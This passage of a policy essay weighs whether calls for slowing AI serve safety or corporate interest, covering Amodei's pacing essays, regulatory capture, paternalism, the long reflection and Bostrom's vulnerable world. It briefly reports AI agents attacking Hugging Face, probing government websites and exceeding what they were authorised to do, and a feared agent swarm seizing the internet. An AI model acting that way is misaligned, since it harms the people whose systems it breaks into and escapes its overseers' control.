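Tristan Harris's movement faced a version of the charge in 2018. In the Guardian essay *Why Silicon Valley can’t fix itself*, Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel described "tech humanists" who wanted to redesign products to be less addictive and manipulative. Their hub was the Center for Humane Technology, whose advisers included the investor Roger McNamee and the president of the taxi company Lyft. Elektor Magazine's *Silicon Valley will not save us from our smartphone addiction* adds that the tech world supplied money and staff.

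Tarnoff and Weigel thought the tech humanists had misdiagnosed the problem. In a passage that runcifex (2018) quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter, in *Nothing to lose but their personal data siphons*, they blame the handful of corporations that own people's digital lives and exploit them for profit. They argue that the tech humanists "personalise and depoliticise" the issue by talking about health, humanity and design. The industry's own designers can fix bad design while its owners keep what they have, but fixing a problem of ownership requires the owners to give something up.

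This is a good objection to any version of the wisdom gap argument whose conclusion is that technologists should be more thoughtful. It doesn't show that news feeds are harmless, since Tarnoff and Weigel also want to change them. By 2023 Harris was telling Frueh that slower development or faster government could close the gap, and both remedies go well beyond design.

Maria Farrell (2020), in *The Prodigal Tech Bro*, was more interested in who gets heard. She described technology executives who have "a sort of religious awakening", come to see their former employers as toxic, and reinvent themselves as experts on taming those companies. Newspapers, think tanks and TED welcome them. In the Biblical parable, the prodigal son hits rock bottom in a pigsty and decides to beg his father for work as a servant. The executives, as she put it in *Story ate the world. I’m biting back* (2020), skip that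 part and go straight to being forgiven.

Farrell allowed that most of these men are thoughtful and well-meaning, but she objected that they displace others. Boffo Socko's *Read The Prodigal Techbro (The Conversationalist)* (2020) quotes her wish that exhausted activists who never took money from Google or Facebook could have a quarter of the attention these men get. One of her examples is Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and defends women and dissidents online. Farrell also thought that the public loses something. Hoizey's *The Prodigal Techbro* (2020) quotes her argument that if those who share responsibility keep control of the story, "we never get to the bottom of how and why we got here".

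Former insiders deserve some of the attention, because they know how the products work. Harris also fits the pattern imperfectly, because his doubts began before he left Google. He was still working there in 2013 when he circulated a slide deck asking colleagues to stop distracting their users. But a former Google designer may know little about what a platform does to a dissident in Lahore, and audiences who hear only from former designers will tend to hear that the answer is better design.

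The status charge is harder to make against Ord, who pledged in 2009 to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. But a field whose members are frugal can still depend on its donors. When Cremer and Kemp first released their critique of existential risk studies in 2021, they said they had fallen out with colleagues partly over whether it would cost them and their institutions funding. If researchers expect to lose funding for criticism, they will publish less of it, and agreement within the field will look stronger than it is.

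### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that governs them to their own advantage. It can happen without bribery, because officials often depend on the firms for technical information and may hope to work for them later. Officials also hear from the firms far more often than from the public, since most citizens have little at stake in any one rule.

Capture explains why an industry might ask for its own regulation. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that reported spending on lobbying the American federal government reached $5.3 billion in 2025, and argues that companies spend this much to get rules that suit them, not just fewer rules. Suppose a safety regime costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue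 of $50 million would spend all of it. The large company may still come out ahead because it has one fewer competitor. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how such rules gain support. Baptists in the American South backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for the day. Neither group had to lie, or even talk to the other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers benefited.

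The story is a reason to check whom the details of a rule help. A law that closed the shops but left illegal sellers alone suited the bootleggers better than it suited people who wanted less drinking. The story doesn't show that drinking is harmless or that the ban was a mistake.

### Amodei's two essays

Critics' main example is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. In it, he wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This is the existential-risk version of the wisdom gap argument, with prevention in place of wisdom and a slowdown as the remedy.

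He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

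Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

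His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the sort of access its employees have. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

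Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this meant letting other people watch what the company did, which is different from slowing down.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei defends his belief in a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asks Congress for a law requiring companies to assess risks before they train new frontier models, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and let regulators hold back models whose safeguards don't match their abilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic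 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Anthropic also took steps of its own this time. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei's assurance that no security incident had caused the delay. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on making future models more capable.

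### Would Amodei's rules protect Anthropic?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted, after the first essay, that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he thought it came second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also thought that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

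Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments put those supervisors there and can fine a bank that ignores them. Karpf asks who would pay AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If people with a stake in the company match that salary, the evaluators aren't independent. If nobody does, the evaluators will sit next to much better-paid colleagues and eventually apply for jobs like theirs. Karpf is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

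The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same complaint about particular people. According to the magazine, METR gets part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of the foundation's founders, Holden Karnofsky, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Dario's sister Daniela, is president. Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage in his writing on AI. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

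If the magazine is right about the money, METR's conflict of interest is real but indirect, since METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture's is more serious, because a firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to upset it. Evaluators' limited access may also be a problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but, partly to protect their own intellectual property, haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised.

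The magazine's larger claim is that pacing would create a cartel. AI companies spend heavily on training because each fears that the others will overtake it. If they all slowed down together, they could spend less. The magazine compares this to a plan Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression, under which trade associations would have kept prices high with government approval. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American antitrust law could treat an agreement to slow AI as competitors restricting output. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies wonder whether the waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

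Yandle's advice to look at the details gives a mixed result:

| Issue | What a company seeking protection would want | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer, including small ones | Companies at or near the frontier |
| State laws | A federal law that overrides them | A federal minimum that states can mostly exceed |
| Lawsuits | Immunity for companies that follow the rules | No immunity |
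| Its own training runs | No interference | Regulators can block them |
| Talks with competitors | A waiver from antitrust law | A narrow waiver for safety |
| Chinese rivals | Limits on their access to chips | Limits on their access to chips |

The first four rows count against the capture charge. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would face none of these duties, and any company able to train a frontier model must already spend huge sums on computing. But the rules would still burden a challenger just as it caught up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a comment by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that gives the version of this story critics favour, in which the leading companies write the rules and then shut others out. The measures in the last two rows would clearly help Anthropic, though Amodei has safety reasons for both.

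A list of principles is also easier to support than a bill. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, recall that several technology companies switched in 2019 from resisting the regulation of facial recognition to welcoming it. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional and let the police keep using the technology. Brennan and her colleagues feared that Amodei's calls for regulation would end in a weak federal law that stopped states from passing stronger ones. He now opposes such a law. A better test will come when Congress has a bill and Anthropic's lobbyists have to say which clauses they would give up.

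### Alexander's replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all the stories about ulterior motives "clearly false". The first of his three reasons is that experts with nothing to sell are equally worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning about AI in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

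People who resign in alarm are not a fair sample of employees. The survey is better evidence, and makes it very hard to believe that companies invented the fear to sell software. So does the age of the argument, since Sagan published his warning in 1994, before any of these companies existed. But a researcher who thinks AI might be catastrophic needn't support Anthropic's plan, and some of the most worried people don't. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes on behalf of a group of researchers who want an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an international agreement. They believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows.

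Alexander's second reason is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a debate about superintelligence and human extinction in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he feared an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories, perhaps coordinating with an international body like NATO. The second and third steps of Amodei's plan look a lot like ideas he and his colleagues discussed years before Anthropic could profit from them.

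This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it doesn't settle why he prefers one remedy to another. Someone who concluded in 2017 that nobody should build advanced AI would not be running an AI company today, so the people who run these companies are bound to be those whose worries, however sincere, were compatible with building it. Nobody has to plan this selection, and it could explain why an executive who fears extinction supports a six-week delay while Lifland, who has no model to train, supports a pause.

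The third reason is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events since then lend this some support. Companies that only wanted mild rules have helped inspire much harsher proposals, including a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A company that wanted to advertise its product could also choose a safer message than that the product might kill its customers. Still, frightening talk could benefit a company without being a brilliant strategy. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". An executive who expected that answer could sound responsible by calling for a slowdown, with little risk that one would happen.

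### What the companies gave up

The companies' sacrifices are a better test of their motives than their statements. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely to make it. A company that slows down alone takes a real risk, but an agreement under which every company slows down fails this test because it could save them all money. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is a sensible way to recruit other companies but does not test their sincerity.

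OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In August, Axios reported that the company had taken a two-week break from some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

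These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its revenue, but a company that cared only about money might have made them too. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and another such incident could have brought lawsuits and much stricter regulation. The delay was also short. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by 26 November OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, less than two months after the earliest date 6.1 could have appeared.

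Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence, because no incident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it, while Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

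There is evidence of what Anthropic has done beyond the blog post *We Must Pace the Frontier* and its sequel. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account by an independent blogger, cites the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, where the company told investors that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month". The blogger points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, but he believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. He also cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

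Anthropic has kept releasing models, though it has paused the general release of some newer ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq, raising $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News. Eleven days later Amodei publicly announced the delay. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% that morning, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though they clearly didn't treat it as a disaster.

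Karpf's complaint that Amodei didn't delay the listing is partly fair, because a company that answers to public shareholders may find it harder to turn down revenue next time. But waiting wouldn't obviously have made AI safer, since Anthropic already had private investors who expected a return. The listing also gave outsiders a legally risky statement about the delay to examine. OpenAI postponed its listing until next year and gave safety as a reason, though The American Conservative suspects that OpenAI's growing losses mattered more. Outsiders rarely have the accounts to tell whether such a decision was a sacrifice or good financial timing.

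As of early December, Anthropic has made a moderate sacrifice that outsiders can't fully verify. The delay is due to end in January unless the company decides that its safeguards still aren't good enough. Extending the delay while Google moved further ahead would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than anything Anthropic did in 2026.

### What a motive can show

Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is called the genetic fallacy. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Likewise, whether Amodei is sincere does not change the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

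An expert's motive affects how much others should learn from what he says. Suppose that if AI were dangerous, any expert would have a 90% chance of saying so. If AI were safe, a disinterested expert might still raise a false alarm 10% of the time, but an expert who gained from alarm might do so 60% of the time. Someone who began with even odds should put the probability of danger at 90% after hearing a warning from the disinterested expert, but at only 60% after hearing one from the other. These figures are invented, but in general, testimony counts for less when the speaker would probably have said the same thing even if it were false.

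The discount applies only to what listeners have to take on trust. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack doesn't depend much on his honesty, because METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published accounts of it. Listeners do have to trust his judgement when he forecasts that a similar swarm could seize the whole internet within a year, and Il Foglio complains that he doesn't explain how he reached that forecast. Some of his statements deserve extra weight because they are awkward for him, such as his admission that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic.

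Motive matters most in deciding who writes the rules. Even a sincere expert has no automatic right to give orders, and assuming otherwise is the expert/boss fallacy again. An expert with money at stake also shouldn't choose and pay the inspectors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

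A government could pay for AI evaluators in the same way, by charging the companies a levy and assigning the evaluators itself. This would answer most of what Karpf says about salaries without rejecting Amodei's idea. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks that Trump is wrong to see no need for regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

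### Investors who want to go faster

Many of the people who say that AI is safe enough also have money in it. Brennan and her colleagues report that Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, has suggested that slowing AI down is akin to murder. In 2023 he used Yandle's story against supporters of AI regulation, and said that people who receive a salary or a grant for spreading alarm are bootleggers. By that standard, an investor who would lose money from a slowdown is a bootlegger too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but isn't worried about AI, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

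The optimists pass Alexander's tests about as well as Amodei does. Some unaffiliated experts share their view, including Riedl, who thinks the talk of self-improvement is hype. LeCun was dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded his company. So investors didn't invent optimism about AI any more than Anthropic invented the fear of it. Andreessen's warning that regulation could protect the biggest companies may likewise be correct, even though he funds their smaller competitors.

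Someone who believes that AI is dangerous can show it by giving up a lead in developing it, but someone who believes that AI is safe has no reason to give up anything, so we learn little when they don't. A better check on investors who object to government restrictions on AI companies is whether they also object to government favours for those companies, such as subsidies or protection from lawsuits.

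## Whether the argument licenses paternalistic slowdowns

A parent who makes a sixteen-year-old wait two years before driving can count on three things that humanity, which Ord compares to a sixteen-year-old, cannot. The teenager will grow up in the meantime, the ban will end on a birthday, and two years of taking the bus costs much less than a serious crash. For a whole society, the step from "we are not wise enough" to "so we should wait" needs three premises that its supporters often leave unstated:

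1. Waiting makes people wiser, or at least better at preventing the disaster.
2. Someone can lift the restriction once it has done its work.
3. The restriction costs less than the risk it removes.

Sometimes all three premises hold. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions. The work then resumed, and regulators later relaxed the rules as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. The second premise failed for supersonic flight. The United States banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, but the rule limited speed instead of noise, so it applied even to quieter aircraft. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered its repeal.

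*Ord on the precipice that faces us* reproduces a passage in which Ord concludes from the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom that "we must act now" to manage today's risks and avert tomorrow's. The long wait he proposes would begin only once humanity was safe.

### Whose good the restriction serves

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism in 1972 as interference with people's liberty for reasons that concern only their own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety is paternalistic, but a law against drunk driving isn't, because it protects other people on the road.

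Much of the broad version of the wisdom gap argument is open to the charge of paternalism. A government that limits how long adults may scroll through a news feed, because scrolling is bad for them, is being paternalistic. Regulating the company instead of the user is still paternalistic. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism, in which the state restricts one group, such as cigarette makers, to protect another, such as smokers, who could have protected themselves.

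Harris has a partial answer in soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice isn't informed or voluntary. Mill thought a bystander could seize a man who was about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If designers built a feed to exploit a weakness in people's attention, users may scroll more than they would have chosen to. A law that turned endless scrolling off by default, but let adults turn it back on, would barely limit anyone's freedom. Children are another familiar exception, and since December 2025 Australia has required the main platforms to keep under-sixteens from having accounts. Neither exception would justify a ban for informed adults who like their feeds.

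Some complaints about social media concern harm to other people rather than harm users do to themselves. If feeds mislead voters, everyone else has to live under the government those voters elect.

The existential-risk version of the argument is mostly not paternalistic. A rule that stops a laboratory from making a deadly virus more contagious protects people who never agreed to the experiment, and it would make sense even if all the staff were willing to die. A harder case is a terminally ill patient who would accept a 10% chance of human extinction in return for a cure. Keeping the cure from her would be paternalistic if the reason were to protect her, but not if it were to protect everyone else. Still, she didn't consent to the delay, and she may die because of it.

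Mill thought that only harm to others could justify interference, but he warned that it doesn't always do so. Defenders of restraint can therefore reject the word "paternalism" and still face the objections that they may coerce more people than the danger warrants, be wrong about the danger, or create a restriction that nobody can end.

### Innovation without permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they appear, and that a government that bases its policy on worst-case scenarios will prevent the best outcomes. One of his main examples is the early commercial internet, which the Clinton administration left largely to private companies. People could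 start websites without a licence, and no one could have predicted which would matter.

Virginia Postrel gives a more general reason in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She divides people into "stasists", who want to prevent or manage change, and "dynamists", who welcome open-ended trial and error. She argues that no planner can know how people will use an invention, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it doesn't exist until they try it. If she is right, a society that stops experimenting also stops learning, and the first premise fails.

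Trial and error can't correct a mistake that leaves no survivors, and Thierer allows for some precaution when the threatened harm is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An engineered pandemic could qualify. With AI, much of the dispute is about which side bears the burden of proof. That side will usually lose, because developers can't prove that a new system will never cause a catastrophe, and their critics can't prove that an unprecedented catastrophe will happen.

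Postrel's argument is more useful for deciding when to pause than whether to. If people learn about a technology mainly by working with it, they will learn little from a pause before it exists, but a pause between the first working version and wide release gives them something to study. Amodei had much the same reason for opposing a slowdown in 2023 and wanting one in 2026.

### The long reflection

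*What is existential security* quotes Ord's strategy for humanity, in which we first reach existential security, then conduct the long reflection, and then achieve our potential. Since the reflection begins only after the danger has passed, someone could support it and oppose any slowdown today, or the reverse. Critics concentrate on the long reflection because it is the most ambitious proposal for waiting in this debate.

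Ord has suggested that the long reflection might last centuries or more. In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years considering what is valuable before they tried to settle other stars. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is 0.001% of its time. MacAskill urges caution because people have confidently believed terrible things. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and took morality very seriously, but he defended slavery.

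Ord would have humanity postpone bold steps that might lock in much of its future, such as redesigning human biology, until it was confident about broadly what it wanted, but he doesn't want to stop everything. He also guesses that existential security would need a bare minimum of binding international rules.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this greatly underestimates how much control it would take to prevent irreversible change. He argues that ordinary choices tend to push in the same direction, so they can add up to such a change without anyone taking a bold step. People bought cars one at a time, for example, and within a few decades many cities had spread out so far that undoing the change would have been very expensive. An authority that wanted to prevent irreversible change would therefore have to control a vast number of small decisions, everywhere, for centuries. Hanson thinks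 only a world government could do that, whereas preventing nuclear wars and pandemics would take much less control.

After generations of waiting in which little happened except discussion, many people would also come to think of a static world as normal, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could prolong it indefinitely. If 190 governments all had to agree, and each independently had a 98% chance of being in favour, the chance that none would object would be about 2%.

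The veto is the easiest part to fix. The reflection could lapse every fifty years unless a large majority renewed it, so a minority could end it but not prolong it. But people who grew up in a static world might happily renew it, and people who hadn't finished reflecting might be outvoted.

Defenders could also forbid only changes that humanity couldn't undo even in principle. Hanson doubts that this distinction helps, because people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they spent enough and cooperated well enough. Someone would have to decide how expensive a change must be to reverse before it is forbidden. A short list of forbidden acts, such as sending settlers to other stars, would be clearer and much easier to enforce. But it would not stop the gradual drift Hanson describes, so humanity might be quite different by the time it reached a decision.

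Stocker thinks humanity would have to make some of the biggest decisions before the reflection could begin. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill hopes that people with enhanced intelligence might take part in it, but whether to enhance people is one of the questions the reflection is meant to settle. This is a serious problem for a plan that first reduces existential risk to almost zero. Less complete security, built on treaties that later generations could amend, would leave more of these questions open.

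Stocker's next objection is that someone would cheat. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that it would rather go than wait, and if others expect this, they have a reason to go sooner. He concludes that the chance of finishing would be zero once everyone knew that cheating was advantageous, unless authoritarian institutions prevented it. That is too strong, since people keep many agreements when they expect others to catch and punish cheats. But this agreement would have to last for about 500 generations, most of which would give something up and never see the result.

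Stocker also doubts that philosophers work better when they are cut off from events. Thucydides hoped to write something of permanent value, but he could only have written it during the war he lived through. Philosophers in a long reflection would have their own society to defend, just as Aristotle did. There may also be no single answer to find. Stocker, following Isaiah Berlin, notes that two thousand years of argument haven't reconciled the classical and Christian ideals of a good life. But people could discover that several kinds of society are good and still rule out the worst ones, since they can know that slavery is wrong without choosing between those ideals.

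Stagnation might make people worse at moral thinking. People in commerce and engineering tend to fail when they misunderstand the world, so they learn to reason carefully and can then apply that habit elsewhere. Growth also lets one person gain without another losing. Without it, people may put more effort into taking from each other, and use moral arguments to claim that their own side deserves more. This is plausible, but growth doesn't guarantee moral progress, since plantation owners made fortunes from slavery in a growing economy. The worry also has little force if people ban star travel during the reflection but still allow trade, research and rising incomes.

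The best defence is to make the reflection much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord didn't mean the idea as an exact proposal, and agrees that freezing progress for a thousand years isn't feasible. But AI might eventually do more of the necessary thinking in a few years than people could do in a thousand. The essay gives a good reason to want that thinking done. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and today they might take factory farming. Even without cruelty, a mistaken moral theory could waste most of the future. Some theories favour creating enormous numbers of barely happy minds, while others consider that a disaster.

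Reflecting for a few years would avoid most of Hanson's objection, because small changes take decades to add up and people would have little time to grow attached to a static world. Stocker's worry about what comes first would remain, since whoever built the AI would already have made choices that affected its answers. One reader of the essay points out that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience. If a conclusion depended on fifty steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 8%. Small experiments in different communities could catch some errors, which is a reason to reflect and experiment at the same time.

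### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the case for much harsher controls. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if anybody had been able to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

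Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, which is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

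Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that greater wisdom would be enough. Suppose 8,000 people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one, and better education or kinder societies halved that number. This would save civilisation only if 4,000 attackers were too few to devastate it and 8,000 were enough. The fatal number could range from one to many thousands, depending on how destructive the weapon was, so Bostrom thinks halving the number of willing attackers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

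A state might have to watch everybody to stop every attacker. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, he considers building it early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would mean creating a system for "turnkey totalitarianism".

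He doesn't recommend this, and he doesn't say whether the benefits of such surveillance outweigh the dangers. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also lists milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

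False alarms would be a serious problem even in an honestly run panopticon. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could. At one in a million, there would be 8,200 such people in the world. A system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real threat.

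The system could also become an existential risk itself, because Ord's definition includes permanent tyranny. If it cut the chance of a catastrophic attack from 10% to 2% but created a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, it would reduce the total risk by about three percentage points. If the chance of tyranny were 10%, the system would increase the total risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. That uncertainty is a reason not to build something so hard to dismantle.

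Most dangers don't require watching everyone. The amount of coercion needed to prevent a catastrophe depends largely on how many people could cause it. Universal surveillance might be necessary if anyone could make the weapon in a kitchen. If a technology needs huge data centres, as frontier AI still does, governments can control it by inspecting a few companies, at least until it becomes cheap enough to run at home.

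### What a year's delay costs

Those who want to go faster can point out that people also die while we wait. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 62 million a year. Suppose, very favorably to the case for speed, that a new technology would immediately end all deaths. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 62 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today, or about 0.76%. If only the lives of people alive today count, and each counts equally, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

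The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| The technology ends all deaths, and the risk of extinction is low | 0.76 percentage points |
| The same, but the initial risk of extinction is 50% | 0.38 |
| The technology prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| Everyone born in the next century also counts | 0.29 |
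| The technology gives those it saves only ten more years | 0.19 |
| There is only a 10% chance that it ends all deaths | 0.08 |

A high initial risk lowers the threshold because people the technology saves from disease may die in the catastrophe anyway. The row for the next century is based on an assumed 132 million births a year. The row for ten extra years compares 620 million lost years of life with the 328 billion that would be lost in an extinction if the average person had 40 years left.

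People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10%. If all of that were extinction risk, a one-year delay would have to remove about 0.7 percentage points of it to be worthwhile, which seems achievable if researchers use the year well. A ten-year delay would have to remove about 7.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the risk. If the risk is one in 2,000, as Fodor estimates, a one-year delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk.

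Counting all future generations makes the risk reduction needed to justify a delay very small. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Reducing extinction risk still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord puts the loss from each year's delay at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 0.00000002 percentage points.

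A threshold that low makes almost any helpful delay look worthwhile, even a very long and unpleasant one, which should make us cautious about relying on it. Thorstad's models also suggest that the future is worth this much only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

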